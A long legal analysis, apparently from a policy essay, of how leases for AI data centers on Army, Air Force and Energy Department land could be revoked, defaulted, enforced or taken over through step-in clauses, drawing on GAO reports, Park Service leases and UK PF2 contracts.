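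At Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, the Army expected its developer to provide about 250,000 square feet of offices by May 2008, but two years later there were only 27,500. The leases set no minimum payment for this situation, and they had no clause letting the Army end them early simply because it had changed its mind.

Part of the trouble at Fort Sam Houston was that the buildings stood in the middle of the base, surrounded by other Army activities. GAO thought the Army should have expected to need them at some point in 50 years. The planned data center at Fort Bliss would be at the edge of the base, next to houses, and the local member of Congress has asked for it to move farther inside. According to Escobar (2026), in *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*, Army representatives replied that sites farther in could interfere with training and testing. If they are right,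 the Army is less likely to need this land back, but it might still want the company to leave for another reason, such as security. Escobar wrote that the Army had not finished its assessments of terrorism risk and physical protection at the site.

A base could also come to need the computers, much as Fort Sam Houston came to need the offices. Since 2008, however, section 2667 has barred leases that commit the department to rent space back for more than $500,000 a year, and Congress later extended the limit to other annual payments. The Army would therefore need a separate contract to buy computing on a large scale.

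### Rights to revoke that a lender might accept

The lease at Naval Base San Diego was one of the seven without a right to revoke at any time, but the Navy could still end it if the federal government needed the property or if the lessee's use of it was inconsistent with the purposes of a federal program.

In a data center lease, the words about federal need would protect the company fairly well if the government only wanted it to stop training a model, because stopping someone else's use of land is not itself a use of the land. They would protect the company less if the government wanted to run its own computers there, because it could then point to a real federal use. The government would still have to deal with the lessee's ownership of the building and with whoever owns the chips.

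The wording on program purposes is much riskier for a frontier developer. A new administration could adopt a program on AI safety or military computing and then decide that the company's work was inconsistent with it. The risk would depend largely on whether the lease identified the program and who decided what was inconsistent with it. A careful lender would probably ask for a list of prohibited uses instead.

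The parties could also agree that the government may revoke at any time if it pays enough to cover the lessee's debts. Two federal rules make this compromise harder to write.

The $500,000 limit on annual commitments might apply if the government paid in yearly installments. A lump sum is arguably not an "annual payment", but a lender would want a firm answer before relying on that.

The Antideficiency Act is probably a bigger obstacle. It generally bars officials from committing the government to spend money that Congress has not provided. In a legal opinion on the Picatinny lease, GAO found that the Army had violated the act by agreeing to an open-ended indemnity in a related escrow agreement. The Army had deleted the provision before GAO issued the opinion. A promise to pay a data center's value on the day of revocation might raise the same problem, because nobody could know the cost in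 advance. A fixed maximum would help, but with tens of billions of dollars of chips in the building, the Army might still have no appropriation large enough to cover it.

### If there is no clause and no finding

Section 2667 does not specify what happens when a military lease omits the right to revoke and no official has found that the omission is in the public interest. If the department later wants the land back, a court could read the right into the lease, treat the whole lease as invalid, or enforce the lease as written.

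Fort Sam Houston comes closest to this situation, since its leases had neither the clause nor a stated finding. But an official may still have made the finding, because the law does not require it in writing and courts usually presume that officials did what the law required. An authorized official who knowingly signed a lease without the clause may have made the finding by signing. The department would have to overcome this argument before a court reached the harder question.

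A court could read a right to revoke into a lease that omits it, because Congress made these leases revocable unless the Secretary decides otherwise. Anyone who deals with the government is responsible for knowing the limits of its officials' authority, so the lessee should have known that its lease was revocable without such a decision. Under the Christian doctrine, courts already add omitted termination clauses to procurement contracts. The case for adding the revocation clause is stronger, because an act of Congress requires it, while only a regulation requires the procurement clauses. The policy also dates back to a 1947 statute and protects land that the military has deliberately chosen to keep.

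This argument is weaker than it looks, because Congress let the Secretary waive the clause. The clause is also hard to describe as deeply ingrained, since the military left it out of every long lease that GAO examined. The argument would have been much stronger for the emergency clause that Congress removed in 1976, which the Secretary had no comparable power to waive.

**Treating the lease as invalid.** The Constitution gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property, and a Secretary has only the part of that power that Congress delegates. If Congress let officials omit a revocation clause only after making a finding, an official who skipped the finding had no authority to sign a lease without the clause, and an unauthorized signature does not bind the United States. A court also could not fairly save the lease by adding the clause, because neither side made that deal. The developer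 would not have signed a lease that the government could revoke at will, and its bank would not have lent against one.

An invalid lease also releases the lessee, which could then stop paying rent and perhaps avoid the cost of restoring the land. That is an odd result for a rule meant to protect the government. GAO also did not suggest that leases with another defect were void. In four of its nine cases, it found at least one lease that lacked a clause, required by section 2667, on renegotiating the lease if the property later becomes taxable. GAO recommended that the services fix this and noted that amending a lease requires the lessee's agreement.

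**Holding the department to the lease.** Section 2667 allows the department to grant a lease without a revocation clause, so at worst the department skipped a step in its own decision-making. It seems unfair for the lessee to lose a building over an omission it cannot see. The statute's earlier wording also helps the lessee. Before Congress reorganized the military laws in 1956, each lease had to "contain a provision permitting" revocation. This suggests that the power to revoke comes from the lease, and that a department without the provision lacks that power. Army officials seem to have assumed as much at Fort Sam Houston, although their caution about the cost is not a legal ruling.

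The finding would then have no force in court, and a careless department could ignore it. But Congress has other ways to enforce the requirement. The military has to notify Congress of certain leases and wait before signing them, and Congress can ask GAO to look at the files, as it did in 2010.

A court would probably hold the department to the lease if an authorized official had signed it and the lessee had built on the land. The court would be more likely to read a right to revoke into the lease if the official had no authority to make the finding, or if emails showed that officials knew about the requirement and decided to ignore it. It seems least likely to hold the lease invalid, unless the lease had more serious defects. A data center company can easily avoid most of this risk by getting the finding written into the lease and asking for proof that the person who signs has the authority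 to make it.

### Terms in the current Army and Air Force offers

The Army attached a sample lease to its request for proposals for the first sites, according to the notice in the U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026). A company accepted the sample by submitting a proposal, and the Army warned that "substantive lease terms and clauses are not subject to further negotiation". The notice includes nothing on revocation, so whether the Army can revoke the Fort Bliss and Dugway leases when the tenant is not at fault depends on the sample and on any changes the Army has made since.

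It is unclear how firm the Army's warning was, since the Army went on to negotiate with Carlyle and CyrusOne. The notice provides for talks with a chosen company about improving the payment to the Army, and the negotiations may cover little else. If the sample allows revocation at any time, both companies bid on that basis and might struggle to borrow unless it is changed. If the sample omits that right, the Army has to make the statutory finding for each lease. Escobar's letter of May 21 said a term sheet for Fort Bliss was still to be signed, so the Army may well have had time to decide.

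The Army used the same approach in June 2026, when its *RFP for Enhanced Use Lease (“EUL”) Opportunity Commercial Power Generation* (2026) offered land for commercial power plants at seven other installations and included a sample lease. If a data center took its electricity from a plant on a separate Army lease, its owner would need to check both leases, because revoking the plant's lease could shut down the computers almost as effectively as an eviction.

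The Air Force chooses a developer before negotiating the lease. The only attachment listed with the Department of the Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025), which covers its first five bases, is the request itself. The department's FAQ covers ownership, water, power and security checks, but not how a lease might end. No lease or termination terms for these bases appear to be public.

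The Air Force has been more open about how long the leases will last. Mesch (2025), in *Air Force planning to lease land at bases*, reports that they can run for up to 50 years, or longer if the government decides that this promotes national defense or is in its interest. The Air Force gave much the same answer to a company that asked, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Lease Of Space For AI Data Centers At Five Bases*. The published answer does not cover revocation, though a 50-year term is worth much less to a lender if the Air Force can revoke it in the third year.

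For the Alaska site, the procurement website Sweetspot carries a machine-written summary of one set of the Air Force's answers to bidders, under the heading Department of the Air Force's *RFLP Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development at Joint Base Elmendorf Richardson* (2026). According to the summary, the lease includes both government termination rights and lender protections. The termination rights could allow revocation at any time, or only the usual termination after a default. The lender protections suggest that the Air Force expects companies to borrow against the lease, which points towards a limited right to revoke. But this is not strong evidence, because it comes from a single line in an automatic summary.

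The full answers would be a better source. A file list for the same Air Force offer has 114 documents, including several sets of questions and answers but nothing labeled as a draft lease. The Air Force also plans to let bidders propose their own construction timetables. If it gives up the right to revoke and accepts a loose timetable, it could end up, as the Army did at Picatinny, with a lessee that holds the land and builds very little.

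### Energy Department land

Section 2667 covers only the Defense Department and the military departments, so it does not apply to the Energy Department. Doran and colleagues trace the Energy Department's power to the Atomic Energy Act and the Department of Energy Organization Act, which allow it to sell, lease or otherwise dispose of land that the government acquired for nuclear purposes. In its request for proposals at Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy (2025) relied on the Atomic Energy Act for authority to grant leases or easements. For Portsmouth, it used the Hall Amendment, a 1993 addition to the Organization Act for sites that the department is closing or reconfiguring.

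None of these laws appears to have an equivalent of the military rule on revocation. The department can ask for a right to revoke or leave it out, with no special finding needed either way. A lessee whose lease omits this right is therefore somewhat safer than one on an Army base, because the government cannot argue that a missing finding changes the lease.

The department can keep control in other ways. Its plan for Idaho National Laboratory divides a lease into periods, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) sets out as follows:

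- 6 to 18 months for permits, design and financing
- one to two years for construction
- an initial operating period of ten years or more, with any renewal subject to a formal review

If the operating period were only ten years, the department could get the land back by declining to renew, without revoking the lease. But ten years would be a poor fit for a deal like OpenAI's 20-year rental in Ohio, because a lender would want the ground lease to last at least as long as the rent payments that repay the loan.

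The Idaho plan is better for a company that has to leave, because decommissioning and restoration would take place in a negotiated period after the lease ends. Under the Army's terms, the lessee has to restore the land before the lease expires, which is practical only if the lessee knows the date well in advance. An Army lease that allowed sudden revocation would need a separate move-out period, or the company might have to abandon equipment it could otherwise sell or use elsewhere.

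At Paducah, a company would need the Department of Energy's written consent before transferring its lease rights to an entity under foreign influence, according to a summary of the department's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer*. This would let the department block such a transfer, but not remove a lessee that keeps its lease.

Little public information exists about the Department of Energy's termination terms. Its April 2025 request for information included a section on terms and conditions for its land agreements, but the request was only for planning and did not commit the department to anything. The text of the Portsmouth lease does not appear to be public. OpenAI presumably asked about the lease's revocation terms before agreeing to rent buildings there, at least if any of them will stand on the federal part of the site.

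## Default, cure and eviction

An agency that cannot revoke a lease at will can still end it if the lessee defaults. For many data centers, this may be the agency's only way to end the lease early without the company's consent, so an agency that wants to remove a company has a reason to look for a default.

No signed lease for a data center on federal land appears to be public. The closest leases available in full are from the National Park Service, which leases government property to companies and nonprofits that pay for improvements. Its *Lease* (2020) with National Links Trust, a nonprofit, covers Washington's three public golf courses for up to 50 years. The agency has since tightened its standard terms, and its *Lease* for Bluffs Lodge, a property on the Blue Ridge Parkway, uses a template from February 2026. These terms show the government's starting position, though a company spending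 billions of dollars would bargain harder than a golf nonprofit.

### What counts as a default

Under both documents, the Park Service can end the lease if the lessee fails to perform any obligation, however minor. A court might refuse to let a landlord take back a valuable property over something trivial, but a lender would want the lease itself to rule out termination for minor failures.

A data center developer could most easily default by missing a construction date, because large transformers and gas turbines can take years to arrive. The 2020 lease excuses delays from material shortages and most government-caused delays. The 2026 template excuses only delays from events that the lessee could neither anticipate nor control, and market conditions don't count. Developers know that transformers are scarce, so the template probably would not excuse a delay caused by a late delivery.

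Selling the company without approval can also be a default. Both documents treat the sale of a controlling interest in the lessee, even further up the chain of ownership, as a transfer of the lease, which requires prior written approval. On these terms, the funds that own CyrusOne would need the Army's approval to sell the company once it had signed the Dugway lease.

The lessee also needs approval for subleases, including one to a tenant like OpenAI if its buildings stood on federal land. A customer that only buys cloud computing is probably not a subtenant, because the template defines a sublease as a transfer of the right to possession. But the approval clause also covers any "right, interest, privilege, or license" connected with the lease, so a careful lessee would ask for an exception for ordinary customers.

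Both documents also require the lessee to occupy the site for the whole term. If OpenAI gave up a building on federal land and no other tenant moved in, Nvidia's guarantee might cover the lost value, but the empty building could still put the land lease at risk.

The Park Service has little reason to write detailed rules on security or foreign ownership, but a military lease would probably include both. Under such a lease, a lessee might default by letting unvetted staff onto the site, refusing an inspection or failing to report a breach. A new foreign investor could also cause a default, even if no one at the site did anything wrong.

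### What reaches a developer that only rents space

A frontier developer that rents from the lessee is not a party to the land lease and cannot default on it, but its conduct can put the lessee in default. The lessee must keep to the authorized uses and obey all applicable laws, including future ones, which the 2020 lease covers "even if unforeseen or extraordinary." If Congress later restricted the training of very large models and the developer broke that law in its rented space, the government could argue that the lessee had defaulted. A prudent lessee would put the same duties into its own lease with the developer, so that it could evict the developer for a breach and keep the site.

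An agency could also write a limit on AI training into the clause on authorized uses. If that clause simply permits a commercial data center, the government would struggle to argue that training a particular model falls outside it. The Park Service's wording covers only changes in the lessee's ownership, so a change in the developer's ownership would not matter under it.

The developer would have little power to stop the lessee from defaulting. The 2020 lease gives outsiders no right to enforce it, so a tenant in OpenAI's position could not demand notice of a default. To get that right, it would need its own agreement with the agency, which ideally would also let it cure the default and stay if the lessee lost the land.

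### Notice and time to cure

The agency first sends the lessee a written notice of default. The lessee's time to cure it depends on the kind of default, and the Park Service has shortened that time considerably since 2020.

| | Golf course lease, 2020 | Template, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid rent | 30 days to cure | 15 days to cure |
| Other defaults | 45 days to cure | 30 days to cure |
| Repairs that take longer | Lease continues if the lessee starts within 45 days and works diligently | No extension |
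| Repeated defaults | Notice and cure time for each | Neither, after two notices in 12 months |
| Late initial construction | Government may end the lease | Lease shrinks to a shorter fixed term |

For a data center, the extension matters more than the number of days, because no company can finish a half-built hall in 30 or 45 days. Under the 2020 wording, the company could keep the lease by starting promptly and continuing to work, whereas under the template it would keep the lease only if the agency chose to wait. The template's rule on repeated defaults is also dangerous for a large campus, where two late reports could use up the notices before any serious default.

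Some defaults, unlike overdue rent, are hard to cure. A company cannot undo a leak of classified information, for example. A good lease would define what counts as a cure in such cases, which might be replacing the people responsible and passing a new inspection.

The 2020 lease lets the Park Service decide whether the lessee is curing a default diligently, but the agency must decide "reasonably", which gives a court a standard for reviewing that decision. The agency may also enter the site, correct an uncured default itself and bill the lessee.

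### The lender's own cure right

A lessee's default could cost its lender the security for the loan, so lenders to private projects usually ask the landowner for several promises:

- The landowner sends the lender a copy of any default notice.
- The lender gets extra time to cure after the lessee's time runs out, including time to foreclose if it needs possession to make the repair.
- If the lease ends anyway, the lender can demand a replacement lease on the same terms for the remaining years.

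The replacement lease protects the lender even if nobody can cure the lessee's default, because the lender can start again with a new operator.

The Park Service's terms give lenders much less protection. The agency may approve a mortgage only if the lender's rights on foreclosure are limited to taking over the lessee's duties or choosing a new lessee, whom the agency must also approve. Neither document's default clause gives the lender notice, extra time or a replacement lease. Both also let the agency end the lease if someone takes it through a court process, which might include some foreclosures. SB Energy's lenders would be unlikely to finance a building on these terms.

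On a military base, security rules could make even a generous cure right hard to use. The lender would need an operator whose owners and staff the department accepted, and a foreign bank might not qualify to hold the lease itself. Lenders could reduce delay by getting a replacement operator approved in advance.

Bankruptcy may give the lessee more time. Both Park Service documents allow termination if the lessee goes bankrupt, but federal bankruptcy law generally makes such clauses unenforceable and stops creditors, including landlords, from acting without the court's permission. The government might try to use exceptions to these rules. The lessee also has to file before the lease ends, because a bankruptcy court generally cannot revive a commercial lease after that.

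### Who keeps the buildings

Under the Park Service template, the government owns the improvements throughout the lease, including those the lessee pays for. When the lease ends, the lessee takes its movable property and leaves the improvements. The 2020 lease rules out compensation for approved improvements whose cost the lessee has not yet recovered through reduced rent. The lessee must also hand over its architectural and engineering drawings, which would help a government that wanted to run a data center itself.

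Under the Army's data center terms, the lessee must remove the building before the lease expires, but a default could leave no time for that. The Army Corps of Engineers has commonly used lease wording that lets the government either keep property left behind without paying for it or remove it at the lessee's expense. Under that wording, a lessee could forfeit the building by failing to clear the site, and a short deadline would make that failure almost certain.

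The chips are probably movable property under either approach. The template gives the government title to fixtures, defined as irremovable parts needed for the basic functioning of the premises, but not to removable trade fixtures. Cooling pipes and built-in electrical equipment would probably be fixtures, while servers that slide out of a rack would not. If another company owned the servers, the lessee's default should not transfer them to the government.

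After termination, the Park Service can demand that the lessee remove its property "immediately" and may impound what remains. Emptying a large AI data center would take weeks at least, and every truck would need permission to enter. A chip owner would therefore want an agreement, signed by the agency, that gives it the right to collect its equipment.

### Getting the lessee out

If the lessee refuses to leave, the government can sue for possession in a federal district court. It has to show that the lease has ended, and the lessee can argue that it never defaulted or that it cured the default in time. The lessee usually stays during the case unless the judge orders otherwise, so a company with a plausible defense could keep its computers running for months or longer.

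The government might instead claim a right of self-help, which would let it retake the property without going to court. The old common law let a landlord do this peacefully. Many states now restrict self-help, though some still allow it for commercial property. It is unclear how far these state rules bind the federal government on its own land. The template's wording on vacating and impounding would help an agency that tried self-help.

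A company in possession can wait for the government to sue and prove its case, but a company that the government has locked out must sue, probably in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order the government to return the land. The Quiet Title Act allows suits in district court over disputed interests in federal land, although courts may treat a lease dispute as a contract claim instead. Even under that act, the government can keep possession during the case and, if it loses, can keep the land by paying for it.

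On a military base, the commander can make it very hard to operate a private facility before any court rules, by barring its workers. In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the Navy took away the entry badge of Rachel Brawner, a cook at a privately run cafeteria inside the Naval Gun Factory in Washington. Officials said she did not meet the security requirements but gave her no details and no hearing. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion by five votes to four, relying on the commander's traditional control over who enters a base. Under a separate criminal statute, a person who returns to a base after being ordered to stay away can go to prison for up to six months.

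*McElroy* would support a commander who barred particular engineers from a data center, but it offers weaker support for barring a lessee's entire staff. Brawner could still work for her employer elsewhere, and the Court assumed that the Navy could not have excluded her on patently arbitrary or discriminatory grounds. A company with a 50-year lease has a property interest that Brawner lacked, and barring its whole staff would amount to eviction. A court might therefore require notice and a hearing, or find a breach, but probably only after the site had been closed for some time.

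A training run could continue for a while after the gate closed, because a frontier developer's researchers work over the network and the machines could run with nobody in the building. Without technicians, broken parts would accumulate, and an on-site power plant that depended on fuel deliveries might run out. A site with its own entrance at the edge of a base, as might be possible at Fort Bliss, would be less exposed to a gate closure. Energy Department sites have no base commander, but the department has its own trespass rules under the Atomic Energy Act.

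### Two leases that ended with little or nothing built

The military ended two enhanced use leases in 2010 because of the lessee's failures. One was at Fort Bliss, where Carlyle now plans its data center. The Army had signed that lease in 2006 for a different project. GAO reports that the Army terminated it because the lessee had made no progress, and that the lease specifically allowed termination for that reason.

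GAO also records that the Air Force ended one of its five leases in December 2010 because the lessee defaulted. This was probably the lease at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, the Air Force's first enhanced use lease, which the New Mexico Institute of Mining and Technology signed, apparently in December 2005. *Kirtland pioneers first enhanced use lease* (Frost, 2006) reports that the institute was to build a commercial complex of at least 20,000 square feet, including a laboratory. The complex seems never to have been built. In Kirtland Air Force Base's *Kirtland hosts Industry Day for Enhanced Use Lease*, an official recalled that the Air Force's research laboratory and the institute "came close to executing" a project in 2006. That is an odd description of a signed lease, but it makes sense if construction never happened.

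Neither termination seems to have produced a reported court case. The lessee had built little or nothing on the land, so it had little to defend and probably no construction lender to object. An agency could recover a data center site just as easily in the first year or two, while the company was still waiting for permits and power. Once the chips arrived, the company would have strong reason to contest a termination.

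### The Washington golf courses

National Links Trust had built on the golf courses it leased and was still running them when the government ended its lease. The Interior Department sent the Trust a notice of default on October 29, 2025. Mike McCartin, the Trust's chief executive, told WTOP (2026) that the notice was two sentences long. On December 30, the department terminated the lease with immediate effect.

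The department alleged that the Trust had not made the capital improvements the lease required. It said it had given the Trust 45 days to propose a cure (Washington Examiner, *Interior Department paves way for possible Trump DC golf course renovation*). It also accused the Trust of missing rent (DiGiacomo-Rapp, 2026, *Trump admin rehires golf nonprofit after monthslong conflict*). President Trump wanted to rebuild one of the courses, East Potomac, as a championship venue.

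National Links Trust denied any default. Its *Statement on lease termination* puts the Trust's capital spending at more than $8.5 million and mentions five years of federal permitting. McCartin blamed the Park Service for the slow timetable. This reply has some force because the lease allowed the Trust to build only after the Park Service had approved its plans, and the agency had promised not to delay approval unreasonably. The department would have had to point to an approved schedule that the Trust had missed.

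The notice looks like the government's weakest point. Four senators argued in a January letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that the lease required the government to identify specific violations. The default clause explicitly requires only notice that the government intends to terminate if the lessee does not cure the default in time. But a lessee cannot cure a default that nobody has described, so a court would probably have required some detail.

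The rent dispute is harder to judge because the public figures do not show whether the Trust paid enough. McCartin said that the Trust had paid more than $600,000 in rent and could offset the rest with about $11 million of improvements. The lease allows such offsets only for costs that the Park Service has approved, under an agreed method, and never against the first $12,500 of rent each month. That minimum would total as much as $787,500 from October 2020 to December 2025, or less if revenue was low in some winter months. A data center that pays its rent in computing could face a similar dispute over which services the Army had agreed to accept.

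No court has ruled on the default, and the Trust does not appear to have sued over it. The Trust agreed to stay on temporarily as operator, so the government did not have to evict it, but work at the Rock Creek course stopped and the contractor began to leave. On May 8, 2026, the department announced a new long-term lease for the Trust at Rock Creek and Langston. A July letter, U.S. Senate (2026), says the Trust would run East Potomac only until the Park Service was ready to start its project there. The department had declared the Trust in default a few months before announcing the new lease. The lease may have been a sensible settlement, but it makes the original default look less serious.

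The DC Preservation League and two local golfers sued in February 2026 over the environmental and historic reviews of the East Potomac project. On November 14, Judge Ana Reyes temporarily blocked the government from closing the park. She found that its stated reasons for the closure, including the lack of a golf operator, were likely a pretext for the redevelopment (Parry, 2026, *Judge Blocks Trump Administration From Closing Park in Golf Course Battle*). At a hearing the day before, Reyes had suggested that ending the Trust's lease gave the government a premise for the closure but was not the real cause, according to ABC News' *Judge temporarily blocks Trump from moving ahead on Washington public golf course* (2026).

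Reyes has extended the order to December 12 and scheduled a hearing for December 8, and the government has appealed. *Trump Attacks Biden-Appointed Judge After Block Extended on DC Golf Course* (Castro, 2026) reports that the course remains open but has no staff, tee times or flagsticks, because the order does not require anyone to operate it. People can still play golf under those conditions, but an order that only preserved access to a data center would do little for a company that had already lost its lease.

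### When the default is an excuse

Reyes was reviewing a decision to close a park, and a court examining a contract default asks somewhat different questions. The best guidance comes from procurement cases, which a court would probably apply to a land lease. The government must prove the default. The court would also check whether the agency gave proper notice, allowed the full time to cure, and caused the delay.

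A bad motive does not automatically invalidate a termination for a real default. In *Schlesinger v. United States* (1968), a supplier was late, but the Navy ended its contract because of pressure from a Senate subcommittee, without judging for itself whether the lateness justified termination. The Court of Claims overturned the default termination. In *McDonnell Douglas v. United States* (1999), about a canceled Navy attack aircraft, the trial court overturned the default termination because the Pentagon's withdrawal of support for the program had driven the decision. The appeals court reversed, holding that the decision only needed a real connection to the contractor's performance.

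Suppose the White House wanted a frontier developer off a base and the lessee was eight months late with a building. After *McDonnell Douglas*, the government could well win if the official in charge had reviewed the delay and decided that it justified ending the lease. Its case would be weaker if it had tolerated the same delay at other sites, or if emails showed that officials had decided to end the lease before they looked for a reason in it. A company that could show retaliation for its public statements might also have a First Amendment claim, which a district court could hear and might remedy with an order, not just money.

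The aircraft dispute lasted 23 years before the parties settled in 2014. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so even a company with a strong case might prefer to settle quickly, as the golf nonprofit did.

The result of a wrongful termination for default depends on the type of agreement. Standard procurement clauses convert it into a termination for convenience, so the contractor gets the usual convenience settlement. A land lease has no such rule unless the parties write one, so a wrongful termination would ordinarily be a breach. If the lease was revocable at will, the government might argue that the lessee lost little, but that argument would be harder to make if the government had waived its right to revoke to attract a lender.

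An agency could try to avoid the problem by adding a procurement-style conversion clause to its lease. Lenders should resist this, because the agency could then declare a baseless default, lose in court and still end the lease on no-fault terms. The clause would restore the right to revoke at will that the lender had asked the agency to give up.

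## Step-in clauses and what they would deliver

Evicting a company gives the government its land back but usually leaves the computers switched off. A government that wants to keep them running for a while needs a step-in right.

The fullest public model of a step-in clause is in HM Treasury's *Standardisation of PF2 Contracts* (2012), a draft standard contract for the UK's PF2 scheme. Under PF2, a company financed, built and maintained a public facility such as a school or hospital, and a public authority paid it a regular fee called the unitary charge. The UK government stopped approving new PF2 projects in 2018, but many older contracts with step-in clauses are still running.

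Like a data center lessee, a PF2 company raises the money and runs the building. But its main customer is the government, while most data centers on American bases would mainly serve private users, so several of the Treasury's terms would need rewriting.

### What lets the authority step in

Under the Treasury's clause, the authority may act if it reasonably believes that it needs to, for one of three reasons:

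- There is a serious risk to people's health or safety, to property or to the environment.
- The authority has to carry out a statutory duty.
- An emergency has arisen.

The contract defines an emergency narrowly. The event must cause or threaten harm such as death, serious disruption or extensive damage. It must also stop the facility or service from working normally and require the emergency services. A fire in a data center's battery room would qualify, but a training run that alarmed officials would not, because the facility would still be working normally.

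The first reason is more flexible, since it doesn't require the emergency services. Officials might rely on it if they believed a model in training could help people make biological weapons. The company could answer that the clause covers only action "in connection with the Service", meaning the service the authority buys, which doesn't include a model a tenant trains for itself. The company would probably have the better argument. An agency that wanted a step-in right over dangerous training would need to write it into the contract.

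The authority can step in even when the company is not at fault. But if the company is in breach, the Treasury expects the authority to wait until the company has missed the agreed deadline for fixing the problem.

National security is not on the list. According to a footnote, it may matter in some projects, and the Ministry of Defence normally asks for a similar right under provisions called "Measures in a Crisis". An American military department would presumably want one too.

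### Notice, scope and duration

The authority must tell the company in writing what it plans to do, why, when it will start and how long it expects to need. As far as practicable, it must also explain how this will affect the company's work. The clause sets no minimum notice period, so the authority could give notice and step in on the same day.

The authority can then take the action it described and any further action that it reasonably believes is necessary as a result. It can take over only part of the facility. At a data center, for example, it might run the power plant while the company continued to run the computers.

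The clause sets no maximum duration either. The Treasury describes step-in as a way to deal with "a serious short term problem", but the clause only requires the authority to estimate how long the step-in will last. A data center lender would probably insist on a fixed limit, because a step-in that lasted a year would be hard to distinguish from a permanent takeover.

During the step-in, the company must give the authority "all reasonable assistance". This could be the most useful part of the clause at a data center, because the company's engineers know how the building works. But this duty binds only the company that signed the contract, so a frontier developer renting space from that company would not have to help.

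### Who pays during a step-in

If the authority steps in when the company is not in breach, it keeps paying the full unitary charge as though the company were still doing all the work. It also covers its own costs and any extra costs the company incurs by helping. If the company is in breach, the authority still pays the charge but deducts what it spends on the step-in.

Suppose the government pays a data center company $10 million a month for computing, and a step-in costs the government $3 million a month.

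- If the company is not in breach, it receives the full $10 million. The government's total cost is $10 million + $3 million = $13 million.
- If the company is in breach, it receives $10 million − $3 million = $7 million. The government's total cost is $7 million + $3 million = $10 million, the same as in a normal month.

Even a company in breach therefore keeps most of its income, which it needs to repay its lenders.

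The formula works badly if most of the income comes from someone else. Suppose the same company also receives $190 million a month from a frontier developer that rents most of the campus. If the government took over the whole site, the formula would still pay the company at most $10 million. The Treasury recognizes the problem in footnotes and tells the parties to agree on other arrangements where a project depends on outside revenue.

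A data center with no government customer would have no unitary charge, so its step-in clause would need a daily rate or a formula based on lost rent. A promise to pay whatever rent was lost could violate the Antideficiency Act, as could a promise to pay for revocation. If the clause did not mention payment, the company would have to rely on the constitutional rules on temporary use of private property.

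### Damage and the return to normal operation

An authority that steps in when the company is not in breach must follow good industry practice, meaning the skill and care of an experienced operator. If it falls short, it must compensate the company for its direct losses. The clause gives no such protection to a company in breach, although the Treasury's commentary could be read as providing for compensation whether or not the company is in breach.

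The Treasury suggests that the parties may want to define "direct loss", and at a data center they should. If a government technician shut off the wrong pump, damage to the servers would probably count as a direct loss. It is much less clear whether the cost of repeating an interrupted training run would count, especially since the developer would bear that cost and the clause protects only the company.

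The authority should try to warn the company before it finishes, and it sends a notice of completion when it is done. The company then resumes its duties. If the company's original breach continues, the authority can move to terminate the contract, subject to the lenders' rights.

The clause has no detailed handover procedure, which may not matter much for a school. But a developer whose servers had been under government control would want to inspect them for tampering and know what officials had copied, and the government would want to erase its own data before leaving. A step-in clause for a data center should cover all of this.

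The Treasury also separates step-in from ordinary rights of access. Under the access clause, the authority can inspect the site at reasonable times after reasonable notice, and fix certain maintenance failures at the company's expense. A federal landlord with similar inspection rights could look at the servers but not decide what they run.

### How the government's right ranks against the lenders'

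PF2 lenders have their own step-in right, which they use to rescue the project when the company is about to lose its contract. Before terminating for the company's default, the authority must give the lenders 120 days' notice during construction or 90 days during operation. Within 30 days, it must also tell them what the company owes and which duties it has not performed.

The lenders can then appoint a representative who shares the company's rights. Once the facility is operating, the authority generally cannot terminate the contract over earlier breaches while the representative or the company is making all reasonable efforts to fix them. The lenders can also transfer the contract to a new company that the authority approves, or step out on 30 days' notice. These terms are far better for a lender than those in the Park Service leases.

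The two step-in rights could overlap, for example if a hospital's heating failed while the lenders were deciding whether to rescue the company. HM Treasury insists that protections for lenders should never restrict the authority's right to step in under the main contract, so the authority could repair the heating without waiting for the lenders.

The lenders come first when the authority wants to take over the company's subcontracts. While the main contract is in force, the authority must wait until the lenders have been repaid, have agreed, have passed up their chance to step in, or have stepped in and then left. If a subcontractor is entitled to leave because the company has breached the subcontract, the authority can usually pay it directly to stay. Once the main contract has ended, the authority can take over the subcontracts.

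This order could cause trouble at a data center, which may depend on separate companies for electricity, chip maintenance and software. The government could enter the building immediately but have to wait for the lenders before taking over the contracts that keep the machines running.

PF2 lenders also agree to give up their security over the assets needed to run the facility when the contract ends. The Treasury thinks they can accept this because they rely on the government's payments, and these assets are unlikely to be major items in most projects. The chips at an AI campus are a major item, so lenders who had financed them would be much less willing to give up their security over them.

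### American data center leases ask for electricity

The Army and the Air Force have asked for emergency rights over electricity, but none of the notices and public statements described below gives the government a right to take over the computers.

The Air Force has described its right in two ways. Its October 2025 solicitation requires "the first right of refusal to power generation" if a project includes a power plant on the site, and does not limit that right to emergencies. Its list of frequently asked questions limits the right to grid outages and says the Air Force will negotiate separately for any power the base obtains. The narrower version seems more likely to appear in the final leases, since few developers would finance a power plant whose output the base could claim even when the grid is working.

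A right of first refusal normally lets its holder buy something before the owner sells it to anyone else, but it does not set a price. A sensible lease would fix the rate in advance so that a base commander would not have to negotiate it during an outage.

The Army's latest terms are more demanding. Under its November 2026 request, each power project must be able to restore electricity to the base within one hour of a grid outage and supply it for at least 14 consecutive days, according to J News Network. Cook reports the same figures and notes that new Pentagon rules will require most bases to be able to run for at least three months without outside supplies. A lessee that met only the 14-day minimum would therefore cover a small part of the period most bases will have to plan for.

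The duty has become stricter since June. Under the U.S. Army's earlier offer of land for power plants, the lessee sells its electricity to private customers in normal times and supports the base only in outages longer than four hours. The Army's January notice, which covered Fort Bliss and Dugway, does not mention emergency power.

These are not step-in rights in the British sense, because the lessee continues to run the plant and sends power to the base. They could still slow down a data center. Suppose a plant produces 150 megawatts, the data center uses 130 and the base needs 40. In a grid outage, the data center would be left with 150 − 40 = 110 megawatts and would have to shut down 20 megawatts of equipment or find another supply. A frontier developer might have to pause part of a training run for two weeks. At a campus with several gigawatts of generation, the effect might be negligible.

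The narrower version of this right applies only when the grid fails, so an agency could not use it to pressure a developer whenever it liked.

The Air Force would buy any computing it wanted under a separate agreement. The Army's sample lease, or the business terms agreement that came with it in January, may include an emergency right to computing. The Energy Department's terms may differ from both.

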